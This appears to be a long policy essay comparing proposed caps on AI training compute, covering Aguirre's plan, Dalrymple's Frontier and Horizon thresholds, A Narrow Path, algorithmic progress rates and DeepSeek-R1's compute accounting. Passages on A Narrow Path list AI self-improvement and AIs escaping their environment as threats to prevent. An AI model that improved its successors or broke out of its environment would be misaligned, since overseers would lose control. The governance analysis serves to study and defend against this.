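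His way of counting compute suits this purpose better than the number does. If an AI system writes the training code for its successor and no person significantly changes it, the compute behind the first system counts toward the second. Each generation's count would include the compute of all the generations before it, so a chain of self-improvement without significant human changes could use no more than 10^27 FLOP in total. At the maximum speed, the chain would reach that limit in 116 days. An ordinary cap on each training run would let the chain continue forever, as long as every run stayed under the cap. The weak point is the exception for human changes, since a company could have an engineer make just enough edits to reset the count.

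Below the caps, Aguirre relies on liability and licensing. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the acute risks arise when one system is strong in all three. A developer of such a system would need government approval of a safety plan before training, and a case for its safety before release. Developers and their partners would also be strictly liable, so victims could claim damages without proving fault. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

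Under Keep the Future Human, small models would be exempt from the strict liability, and their developers would only have to supply credible estimates of compute and speed. The ceiling for this exemption is at least ten times below the caps, so it could be as high as 10^26 FLOP. At that ceiling, GPT-4.5 would have qualified, and a company could train a system strong in all three respects with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and still avoid strict liability, though not the licensing rules. A government that adopted the plan would do better to set the ceiling nearer the reporting level.

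### Room for the next models

The headroom makes the proposal easier to accept. No company would have to withdraw a product, as OpenAI would have under Miotti's draft treaty, and no government would have to justify to voters the loss of software they use. The essay's website, Keep the Future Human, describes the proposed measures as politically feasible and says that governments shouldn't stop people from building and using AI in general, because the benefits are tremendous. Aguirre also endorses a stricter plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would put all frontier development under one international body, but he expects it to require even more political will.

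A high cap also leaves time to set up the means of enforcing it. In Aguirre's example, the American government would first ask companies not to start runs above 10^27 FLOP, which would affect them little at first. Within about a year, it would require companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and chipmakers to add the controls to their hardware. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would follow, with power to raise or lower the limit. Inspectors would have practised on smaller runs by the time a company wanted to exceed 10^27 FLOP, and lowering a limit that already works is easier than creating one.

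The higher speed limit also avoids a practical problem. Aguirre had warned that if AI hardware kept getting about 30 per cent cheaper each year, a top consumer graphics card could reach 10^16 FLOP/s within a decade or so. The government would then be regulating gaming hardware. At the same pace, a consumer card would take about 35 years to reach 10^20 FLOP/s.

However, the cap may allow the models that its supporters fear. If the largest training runs had kept growing four- to fivefold a year from GPT-4.5's level, they would have reached 10^27 FLOP in about two years. The Future of Life Institute's announcement of its podcast interview *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025) warns that companies are likely to build AGI soon, possibly within years. If that is right, they may well do it with a model the cap permits, and only the liability and licensing rules would constrain them.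 Aguirre wants the caps and liability first because he expects comprehensive regulation to take longer than the pace of AI progress may allow.

Aguirre's earlier essay also weakens the case for a higher cap. He argued that people could get nearly all the benefits they want from AI without going beyond the models of the day. He cited the economist Michael Webb, who thought GPT-4 and its contemporaries were enough for 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. He also noted that DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If he is right, a cap at 10^25 FLOP would sacrifice few benefits, and the main advantage of allowing 10^27 is winning the agreement of companies and governments that would reject the lower number.

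Political feasibility may be a good enough reason to set the cap above existing models. A 10^27 FLOP cap that governments adopt prevents more than a 10^25 FLOP cap they reject, provided that danger doesn't begin between the two. But political feasibility doesn't show how safe a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would be. Anyone who defends the number should acknowledge this, because the phrase "hard cap" suggests that someone has judged training below it to be acceptable.

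### Aguirre's own doubts

Critics seem to have paid little attention to this number, and the most useful objections to it are Aguirre's own. He calls total compute a "very imperfect" proxy for ability, and ability is itself only a proxy for risk. He concedes that such a scheme will meet resistance over privacy and surveillance, and that in effect it resembles nationalising computation, although he finds this safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI. In *Close the Gates* he also raised the possibility that someone could write a superhuman system entirely in ordinary code, with no neural network, so a cap would not cover it.

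He also worries about faster hardware. At the rates Lee calculated, the largest AI data centre of December 2025 would reach 10^27 FLOP in about two and a half months. The Microsoft site planned for the end of 2027 would need less than a week, which leaves an inspector little time to notice the training run.

Better algorithms are the most serious problem for a fixed cap. Aguirre cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems improved as quickly, he writes, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". After five years at that rate, training would need about 100 times less compute. A company could then match the strongest model that the cap allowed in 2025 with only 10^25 FLOP, and a model trained at the cap would match one that needed 10^29 FLOP in 2025. Aguirre responds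 that the agency can lower the limit, but he gives no schedule for doing so and no rule for deciding how far.

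## Limits that move as algorithms improve: the Frontier and Horizon rules and A Narrow Path

Before Aguirre's agency could lower its limit to offset better algorithms, it would need to know how fast they improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a cap that starts at C has to follow this path to keep the ability out of reach:

cap after t years = C ÷ r^t

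The published estimates of r run from about 3 to about 60.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI produced the standard estimate in 2024. They used more than 200 results that language models achieved between 2012 and 2023 on two standard collections of text to estimate how much compute it took to reach a given accuracy at predicting the next word. That amount halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year, which most writers round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. MIRI uses the same figure to explain its own cap, but adds that more recent data seem to show a much faster trend.

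MIRI followed this up in December 2025 with a study of models from 2023 to 2025. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index of benchmarks, and tracked the least compute that had been enough to reach each score. That amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one combines the results for different scores. Epoch published another estimate the same month, a factor of about 6 a year with a very wide range.

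Ho's and MIRI's figures differ partly because they measure different things. Ho's covers pre-training and measures how well models predict text, while MIRI's includes post-training and measures how well they solve problems. Post-training can greatly improve a model's answers to exam questions without making it much better at predicting the next word of an article.

MIRI also measured how fast others match a result that somebody has already achieved, which is easier than achieving it first. Once a company has reached a score with 10^25 FLOP, its competitors know that the score is possible and may know roughly how the company did it. They can train a smaller model on the larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, or prepare it for the particular tests in the index, which raises its score more than its general ability. And because the study uses the models with the lowest compute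 for each score, it tends to select those whose compute Epoch has underestimated. The true rate of catching up could therefore be well below 60, though only large errors would bring it down to 3.

The rate a drafter should use depends on where the cap is. PauseAI's 10^25 FLOP is below the training compute of many existing models, so one thing the cap has to prevent is a company matching those models within the limit. MIRI's range applies to this kind of catching up. Aguirre's 10^27 is meant to prevent a system that nobody has built. Its developer would have no stronger model to copy, so Ho's slower rate is probably the better guide. A rate of 16 or 60 shouldn't last under a cap, because developers have nothing left to copy once the best permitted models match the strongest older ones.

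The table starts from a cap of 10^25 FLOP and holds ability at the level that this much compute achieves today. The server in the fourth column has eight H100s running at full speed. The last column gives the time until the cap falls to 10^21 FLOP, the level at which Miotti's 2023 treaty would have begun regulation.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after one year | Cap after two years | Time for one server to use up the two-year cap | Years until the cap is 10^21 FLOP |
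|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.4 years | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 years | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 8 weeks | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4 days | 2.3 |

A cap that keeps up with fast algorithmic progress soon becomes too low for inspectors to enforce. After two years at the slowest rate, the cap falls to about 10^24 FLOP, the level Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023. An agency could still enforce that, because reaching it in a few months takes hundreds of chips. At 16 times a year, the cap falls below the compute used to train GPT-3, and a single server can exceed it within two months. At 60 times a year, it would affect university laboratories and some hobbyists.

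### The Frontier and Horizon thresholds

David A. Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, tried to include a way of revising the cap in the rules that set it. The rules appear in *Compute Thresholds* (2023), a post listed under his name on the *Compute Governance* page of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. He was worried about a "lab leak", his term for an accident with a dangerous model while its developer is still training it.

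The rules have two thresholds. Above the Frontier threshold, a developer may train a model only under the supervision of national or international inspectors who have no financial or other ties to the company. The inspectors test the model for dangerous abilities at several points during training, using a fixed share of the run's compute, and can pause the run if they find evidence of danger. The company can appeal. Above the higher Horizon threshold, the rules forbid training by default. An exception needs a supermajority of an expert board and the consent of every government that is party to the rules. This is harder to get than the two-thirds vote in the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website.

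Dalrymple gives neither threshold a starting value and concentrates on how they should move. Both would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, so that the end of a pause would not bring a sudden jump in what AI can do. When somebody discovered a more efficient way to train, a neutral international board of experts could vote to lower the thresholds through a formal but very fast procedure.

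He doesn't give a daily rate either. Suppose it were 0.1 per cent, which compounds to 44 per cent a year. If methods also improved threefold a year, the most capable permitted model would improve as if its developer had 1.44 × 3, or about 4.3, times as much compute each year. To cancel this, a board meeting quarterly would have to divide the thresholds by about 1.4 each time. If methods improved 16-fold a year, it would have to divide them by 2.2, and if they improved 60-fold, by 3.

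Dalrymple intended the daily rise to let ability grow slowly. But even under a fixed cap, better methods alone would allow threefold growth a year. If the aim is the equivalent of 44 per cent more compute a year, the cap has to fall by about half each year. A rising schedule makes sense only if the board reliably offsets every improvement in efficiency, and the thresholds keep rising if the board is slow or deadlocked. A safer default would be for the cap to fall by 0.3 per cent a day, which offsets threefold yearly progress. The board could then vote to slow the fall if methods improved less than expected.

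The trigger for a cut is also narrow, because the rules refer to new discoveries. Some improvements do arrive that way. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, so the same compute could produce a much better model. A board could have read the paper and voted for a cut within weeks. But much progress comes from many small changes to data and training, and companies keep a lot of them secret. Inspectors at runs above the Frontier threshold would see some of these methods, but not what a company had learned from small experiments below it.

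Dalrymple's way of counting compute handles catching up better. A model's total includes the compute of any earlier model that its developer fine-tuned, and of any model that generated some of its training data, however many steps back. The total also weights operations by the precision of the numbers. Distilling a large model into a small one would therefore gain a company nothing, because the small model's total would include the large one's compute. Aguirre's similar rule in Keep the Future Human is hard to apply to internet text of unknown origin. Under Dalrymple's rule, a developer who starts from random numbers and uses only data that provably existed before September 2021 has no earlier compute to count. A model trained this way knows nothing of later events. To include newer data, its developer must trace where that data came from.

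With distillation counted, the thresholds would mainly have to offset new methods and better data, so the relevant rate would probably be closer to Ho's 3 than to MIRI's 60. This is an advantage over caps that count only the final run.

### Twenty years without superintelligence

*A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, relies less on adjusting its compute limit. Miotti and Bilge, who had each drafted a treaty in 2023, wrote it with Dave Kasten and James Newport. Its first goal is to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Scholefield and colleagues note in their review that the plan measures compute rather than the number of parameters because inspectors can monitor compute more easily, and that it leaves measures of training data for later work.

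The plan's compute limits are probably the ones that *How to Catch a GPU* attributes to Miotti, a ban above 10^27 FLOP and regulation above 10^25. This is a guess, because Miotti gives no compute figures in his Future of Life Institute Podcast interview about the plan, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He does explain the plan's 20 years, which he calls a forcing function because drafters have to ask whether each measure would really last that long. He also thinks governments need about that much time to build new institutions and a science that can measure intelligence.

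A fixed cap fails this test. At Ho's rate, 20 years of progress would divide the compute needed for a given ability by 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. An ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would then take 3 × 10^17, which a single H100 performs in about five minutes. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but Miotti's own forecast leads to a similar conclusion. He expects superintelligence within 3 to 15 years, and the 15-year figure assumes that compute growth slows while algorithms keep improving. A cap on compute would create similar conditions, so on his figures it might delay superintelligence for about 15 years, but the plan needs 20.

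Miotti is aware of this, and describes compute as the best available stand-in for intelligence, which nobody can yet measure directly. *A Narrow Path* therefore surrounds the cap with other rules. The blogger starship006 (2024) lists the conditions that the plan is meant to satisfy:

- no AIs that improve other AIs;
- no AIs that can break out of their environment;
- no AIs whose behaviour and abilities nobody can bound in advance;
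- no AIs general enough to reach superhuman level across a wide range of tasks.

One of the rules limits the speed of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. The speed limit is meant to lengthen breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control for how long a state would need to build a weapon after deciding to break an agreement. Miotti describes the ceiling as "pretty high", but low enough that a data centre breaking the rules would need years to train a forbidden model, or would have to smuggle in more chips.

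Suppose a dangerous system needs 10^27 FLOP and the drafters want a breakout time of two years. This gives:

10^27 FLOP ÷ (6.3 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s

That is 16,000 H100s running at full speed, far fewer than the largest companies have in one place. The limit would be severe, but better methods would soon weaken it because the operator could wait for them before starting.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Breakout time today | If the run starts in one year | If the run starts in two years |
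|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 years | 8 months | 81 days |
| 16 times | 2 years | 46 days | 3 days |
| 60 times | 2 years | 12 days | 5 hours |

So the limit on data centres has to fall as fast as the cap. It is still useful in its own right because it slows down any violation and gives inspectors time to notice. At the slowest of the three rates, inspectors would have almost three months even after two years without a revision.

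The plan would respond to a breakthrough in efficiency with a test of ability. Governments would compare AI systems with people who work remotely and treat any system that beat them as having crossed the compute threshold, however little compute its developer had used. This is a better test than PauseAI's exam score because it is closer to the work that people fear AI will take over, including AI research. It also needs no estimate of r. But a developer can run it only on a finished model, so it can't prevent the training. It works best as a warning that the cap has become too high, if models improve gradually enough to do slightly better than remote workers before they do much better.

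The ban on AIs that improve other AIs could slow algorithmic progress directly, and it drew most of the criticism. One reader of the authors' summary suspected that it would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to matter, and starship006 also thought the conditions costly. The authors replied that the ban covers only "found systems", which a computer has produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write. Another reader pointed out that nearly every useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is a found system. But the ban would still let human researchers look for better algorithms. A different reader called this the plan's main weakness, because governments can't easily stop such research by monitoring large data centres.

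### How often, and by how much

Yudkowsky had proposed a simpler rule in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He wanted a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would lower it over the coming years as training became more efficient. He gave no number. A ceiling that only falls moves in the right direction as algorithms improve, and a company has nothing to gain by lobbying for an increase. But the rule provides no way to raise the ceiling if the first number is too strict, and it doesn't specify who decides how far to lower it.

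The other proposals leave that to a conference or a regulator. Miotti's 2023 treaty has its yearly conference, and Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. The interval matters because the permitted models keep improving between meetings. If an agency sets the right number at each meeting, the cap will be too high by these factors just before the next one:

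| Time between revisions | At 3 times a year | At 16 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 | 16 | 60 |
| Two months | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |

An agency could cover the gap with a safety margin of the same size. If it revised the limit every two months, a factor of two would be enough even at the fastest measured rate. A yearly conference would need a factor of between 3 and 60, and its members would have to agree on the figure before they knew which rate was right.

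Heim and Koessler were writing about triggers, whereas each revision of a hard cap changes which training runs are illegal. A company that starts a three-month run in January needs to know that the run will still be lawful in March. The rule could apply the limit in force on the day a run begins, but then companies would rush to start large runs before each meeting. Dalrymple's rules have no provision for runs already under way when the board votes to lower the limit.

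Frequent meetings also don't help an agency that assumes the wrong rate of algorithmic progress. If it lowers the cap by a factor of 3 a year when algorithms are improving by a factor of 16, the cap will be 28 times too high after two years. If they are improving by a factor of 60, it will be 400 times too high. An agency that assumes 16 when the true rate is 3 will have a cap 28 times lower than necessary after the same period. It would do better to measure progress than to forecast it. Every two months, it could test the best models trained under the cap against a fixed standard and lower the cap if they had improved. Each correction would come one interval late, which the margin could cover as long as progress was steady. A sudden discovery on the scale of Chinchilla could use up the whole margin.

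Existing law offers little evidence that regulators would act this quickly. Scholefield and colleagues find that the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order and California's SB 1047 all let an official or agency make changes without a new vote by legislators. Only the AI Act is in force, and it lets the Commission amend its threshold in response to algorithmic improvements. The threshold was 10^25 FLOP when the European Union adopted the law in 2024, and it had not changed by July 2026. At Ho's rate, the compute needed for a given ability fell about ninefold in that time. A trigger arguably shouldn't fall anyway, but the example suggests that an agency with the power to revise a number may leave it unchanged for years.

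Of these designs, only revising the cap every few months could keep pace with the measured rates of algorithmic improvement, and only until the cap became too low to enforce. The alternative is to slow that improvement. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that preventing superintelligence for decades essentially means stopping AI research and development, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research, so that its cap can stay unchanged for longer. The restrictions would have to work very well. Even if they cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the compute needed for a given ability would still fall more than 3,000-fold in 20 years.

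## DeepSeek-R1 and the computation a cap may leave out

Lowering a cap as algorithms improve works only if everyone counts compute the same way. The total for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, can be less than 10^24 FLOP or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on what a treaty counts and in which unit. DeepSeek has published far more about R1's training than other developers of reasoning models have about theirs.

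### What went into the model

R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in their paper *DeepSeek-R1*, put its training text at 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula then gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* gives about the same figure for a 55-day run, which corresponds to roughly 2,000 H800s (the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China) running at 23 per cent of their peak speed. Some people doubted the figure because V3 performed so well for its compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much and did significantly worse on benchmarks, a difference Epoch attributes to V3's better architecture.

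DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training made answers like the correct ones more likely. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, rewritten to read better, and applied reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

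A later revision of the paper gives the cost in chip time. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 and R1 took 41,000, for a total of 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. For the H800, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and assumes 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating text. This gives:

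147,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 5 to 20% ≈ 3 × 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP

The hours DeepSeek published imply that training R1 from its base model took 1 to 3 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. Before they were published, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had cited an estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20 per cent, based on 2 trillion generated tokens. The settings in DeepSeek's paper make that look far too high. R1-Zero produced 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, and each answer was limited to 32,768 tokens until DeepSeek doubled the limit near the end. Even if every answer had reached the limit, the total would have been about 0.2 trillion tokens. R1-Zero accounts for more than two-thirds of the hours, so the rest of the training is unlikely to make up the difference, and the earlier estimate was probably 6 to 20 times too high.

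### What each stage added to the scores

The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 (a mathematics contest for American high-school students), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU (the knowledge exam PauseAI used in its 2025 definition), as well as ratings from Codeforces, a programming contest site. V3 is the chat model DeepSeek built from the same base as R1, but without the reasoning training.

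| Model | Compute added | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Codeforces | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 15.6% | Not reported | Not reported | 87.1% |
| V3 | Not reported | 39.2% | 59.1% | 1134 | 88.5% |
| R1-Zero | 2 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1444 | 88.8% |
| R1 | 3 × 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, including R1-Zero | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 | 90.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised the AIME score fivefold with at most about 2 per cent more compute. The gain was probably not memorisation, because R1 also solved about 11 of 15 problems on the 2025 contest, which took place after its training, while V3 solved about three. All the training after pre-training added less than four points on MMLU. V3-Base exceeded PauseAI's limit of 86 per cent on that exam, though its training used a third of the compute that PauseAI would allow.

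These gains still depended on the size of the pre-trained model. Guo and colleagues first tried the same kind of training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME, while larger models did. The gains also did not extend to following instructions, where R1-Zero scored 46.6 per cent on one test against 58.6 for V3-Base, and DeepSeek needed the later stages to fix this.

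### Post-training

Counting post-training barely changes R1's total training compute, but the compute a stage uses is a poor guide to its effect. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* makes the same point about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which did far better than its likely predecessor GPT-4o on mathematics and science tests without much more training compute. Epoch attributes the improvement to a major algorithmic innovation. Even a rule that counted all of o1's post-training would have given the two models similar compute totals.

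The omission may matter more for later models. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, OpenAI said that o3, its next major reasoning model, used ten times as much reasoning compute as o1. OpenAI published no absolute figures, so Epoch used R1 as a stand-in for o1. Ten times the R1 estimate based on DeepSeek's reported hours is between 3 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Another tenfold increase would give between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, at least about as much as V3's pre-training. A developer at that level would report roughly half its compute, or less, under a rule that counted only pre-training.

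In *The promise of reasoning models*, Epoch AI expected companies to scale up reinforcement learning because it was still cheap. It cost an estimated $1 million for DeepSeek-R1, while leading companies often spend tens of millions of dollars on pre-training. MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit for post-training.

Trial runs could change the total more than R1's post-training did. DeepSeek's 147,000 hours leave out its early experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips, and *DeepSeek-R1* also describes failed attempts with other models and methods. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for less than half of companies' spending on research and development compute. If DeepSeek followed that pattern, counting its other research would more than double the total. But much of a company's research serves several models, and a regulator would have to decide how to divide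 that compute among them. Keep the Future Human leaves out any trial model that a person decides to discard. The Frontier and Horizon rules count everything in a model's causal history, which could include a failed experiment if it changed how the developer trained the next model.

### Computation when the model runs

R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, it used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8 per cent. GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens on average and solved 24.7 per cent. Generating text takes only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so an average R1 solution costs:

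2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 8,793 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP

R1 would have to solve about five billion problems to use as much compute as its pre-training did. Adding the compute of one answer to the total, as Aguirre proposes, therefore barely changes R1's total. Even one of o3's most compute-intensive puzzle answers, which Aguirre put at up to 10^22 FLOP, would add only 0.3 per cent to a total the size of R1's.

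When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers late in training, both their length and their accuracy jumped. Taking a majority vote among many answers raised R1's score on AIME 2024 from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent. A majority vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. Guo and colleagues explain that GPT-4o's answers are independent attempts that can't correct one another, whereas R1 can notice a mistake and go back. Extra computation at run time seems to help most when a developer has trained the model to use it.

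This supports Tan's objection about run-time compute but also shows that counting that compute in the total would not fix the problem. A limit on training compute would have to be low enough to account for what the model might do with longer answers.

Miotti's draft treaty is unclear about which computation counts toward its limits. It defines compute to include what it takes to validate, deploy and run a model, but its limits apply to the compute "required to develop" one. The word "required" is also ambiguous, because a developer may have used twice the compute that a better method would need. The limits probably apply to the amount actually used, because that is the only amount an inspector could establish from records.

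### Data from other models and inherited compute

Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek did not deliberately use synthetic data to pre-train V3-Base. But they found that some of the web pages in the training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and V3-Base may have learned from these indirectly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) mentions press reports from January 2025 that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1.

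Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model was trained on the outputs of other models. Epoch AI suspected that xAI had trained the ordinary version of Grok-3 on the outputs of reasoning models, but only because that version did unusually well on a mathematics test.

If some of the answers on those web pages came from GPT-4, a rule that counts every model that supplied training data would add GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to R1's total, raising it from 3.4 × 10^24 to about 2.4 × 10^25. The Frontier and Horizon exemption for text from before September 2021 would not cover all of V3-Base's text, which runs to July 2024. Counting the larger model's compute in full makes sense when a developer deliberately trains on its outputs. For accidental traces, a rule could reasonably exempt outputs that make up less than a set share of the training data.

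DeepSeek's earlier model V2.5 also contributed to R1 by writing test cases that the company used to check R1's programs. If V2.5 took about as much compute as DeepSeek-V2, which Epoch puts at 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, counting it would add nearly a third to R1's total. A total that includes every computation that could have changed the result has to include this compute, though the addition seems excessive for a modest contribution.

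The same question arises for models that learn from R1. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller open models by fine-tuning them on R1's 800,000 examples. One of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0. With three passes over the examples, the fine-tuning took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Keep the Future Human would also count the training of R1, which took over a thousand times more computation. That seems right here, since the small model's scores depend heavily on R1.

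California's vetoed SB 1047 treated inheritance differently. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a derivative of the original unless the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 was too small for the bill to cover, but by the same rule R1 would be a derivative of V3-Base, because R1's post-training used at most about a three-hundredth of that amount. The rule suits a law that assigns responsibility between companies, but it would be a poor way to identify new abilities, because R1 gained so many of them after pre-training.

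### The unit

Miotti's treaty counts 32-bit operations, and Aguirre's essay counts 16-bit ones. Epoch AI measures V3's pre-training in 8-bit operations, which the H800 performs faster than 16-bit or 32-bit ones. There is no agreed way to convert between these counts.

If an agency converts by the number of bits, V3's pre-training comes to 8 × 10^23 FLOP in Miotti's unit, which is below Miotti's cap of 10^24, but 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in Aguirre's unit, which is above it.

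The Frontier and Horizon rules instead weight each operation, counting an 8-bit multiplication as 1.0 standard FLOP and operations with more bits as slightly more. The table compares the two methods for a run with as many operations as V3's, using the 8-bit operation as the unit in both.

| Number format | Frontier and Horizon weight | Total with that weight | Total in proportion to bits |
|---|---|---|---|
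| 8-bit | 1.0 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 1.2 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 64-bit | 1.33 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The proposed weights are meant to reflect how much each operation contributes to the finished model. They differ by a third between 8-bit and 64-bit operations, although the number of bits differs eightfold. The weights are negotiable under the rules, which suggest basing them on experiments that train the same model in different formats and compare how well each version predicts text.

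Because a cap is supposed to limit what a model can do, an operation's contribution to capability is a better basis for counting it than its number of bits. If an 8-bit operation contributes nearly as much as a 16-bit one, converting by bits would undercount an 8-bit run by about half. DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence that it does, since V3 did better than Llama 3 70B despite its low-precision arithmetic, but the two models also differ in architecture.

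### One model under six rules

The choices combine as follows for R1. The two rows that include GPT-4 assume that an inspector counted it as a source of training data, and the last row also assumes that DeepSeek-V2.5 and GPT-4 were trained with 16-bit numbers.

| What the rule counts | R1's total | Above 10^24 FLOP? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, converted to 32-bit by bits | 8 × 10^23 | No | No |
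| Pre-training, in the operations used | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Pre-training and post-training | 3.4 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| The same, plus DeepSeek-V2.5 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| The same, plus GPT-4 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with Frontier and Horizon weights | 3.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

The highest total is about 36 times the lowest. Most of that range depends on whether one converts by bits and whether one counts GPT-4. Post-training, which made the most visible difference to what R1 can do, changes the total by at most about 3 per cent.

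### Hooker's objection and the filter reply

The AI researcher Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Scholefield and colleagues summarise her argument as saying that scaling laws are observed patterns rather than scientific laws, which limits how well compute can stand in for risk. R1, which came later, is a good example because it solves five times as many AIME problems as V3-Base with nearly the same total training compute.

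In the same year, Heim and Koessler defended thresholds as an "initial filter" for identifying models that may pose a high risk. They accept that compute is imperfect, but they think it is easier to measure than the alternatives. Training algorithms and model architecture are hard to quantify, and there is no objective or standardised way to measure the quality of data. A filter only has to be right often enough to be useful, so Hooker's objection is much less damaging to it than to a threshold that decides alone which models are high-risk.

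The reply doesn't work for a ban. Under a trigger at 10^24 FLOP, the choice between the first two rows of the table determines whether anyone examines R1, but under a cap at that level it determines whether DeepSeek may train R1 at all, and no later test can correct a mistake in either direction. Someone who wants to use the filter argument for a ban has to add a second stage, such as the vote on exceptions in the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website. Proposed runs above the cap would then go to review, much as Heim and Koessler had in mind, but the review would happen before there was a model to test.

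A supporter of a cap could also argue that it only has to be low enough that nothing below it is dangerous. The supporter accepts that this may forbid some harmless models, so the cap doesn't have to predict the risk of each model above it. This claim is easier to defend than a close link between compute and risk.

DeepSeek's experiments give it some support. The smallest models did not benefit much from reinforcement learning alone. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-4o on AIME (28.9 per cent against 9.3), but lower on science questions (33.8 against 49.9) and on a programming test (16.9 against 32.9). Size seems to limit how broad a model's abilities can be.

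But R1 also shows how far a model can improve at a given level of pre-training. Anyone who judged 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP safe when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 would have relied on a model that solved 39 per cent of the AIME problems. A month later, R1 solved 80 per cent with nearly the same total training compute. Exact definitions in the treaty can remove most of the 36-fold spread, but no definition in the table separates V3 from R1. The cap would need a margin for training methods not yet invented, and R1's scores can't show how large that margin should be.

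## MIRI's 10^24 FLOP: a limit below existing models

MIRI's draft treaty sets its cap below the training compute of many existing models, which leaves some room for better training methods in the future, and it restricts the research that would produce them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the draft. All four authors belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress toward superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

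### What the treaty would forbid

The draft contains three limits on training:

- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may post-train a model with more than 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.
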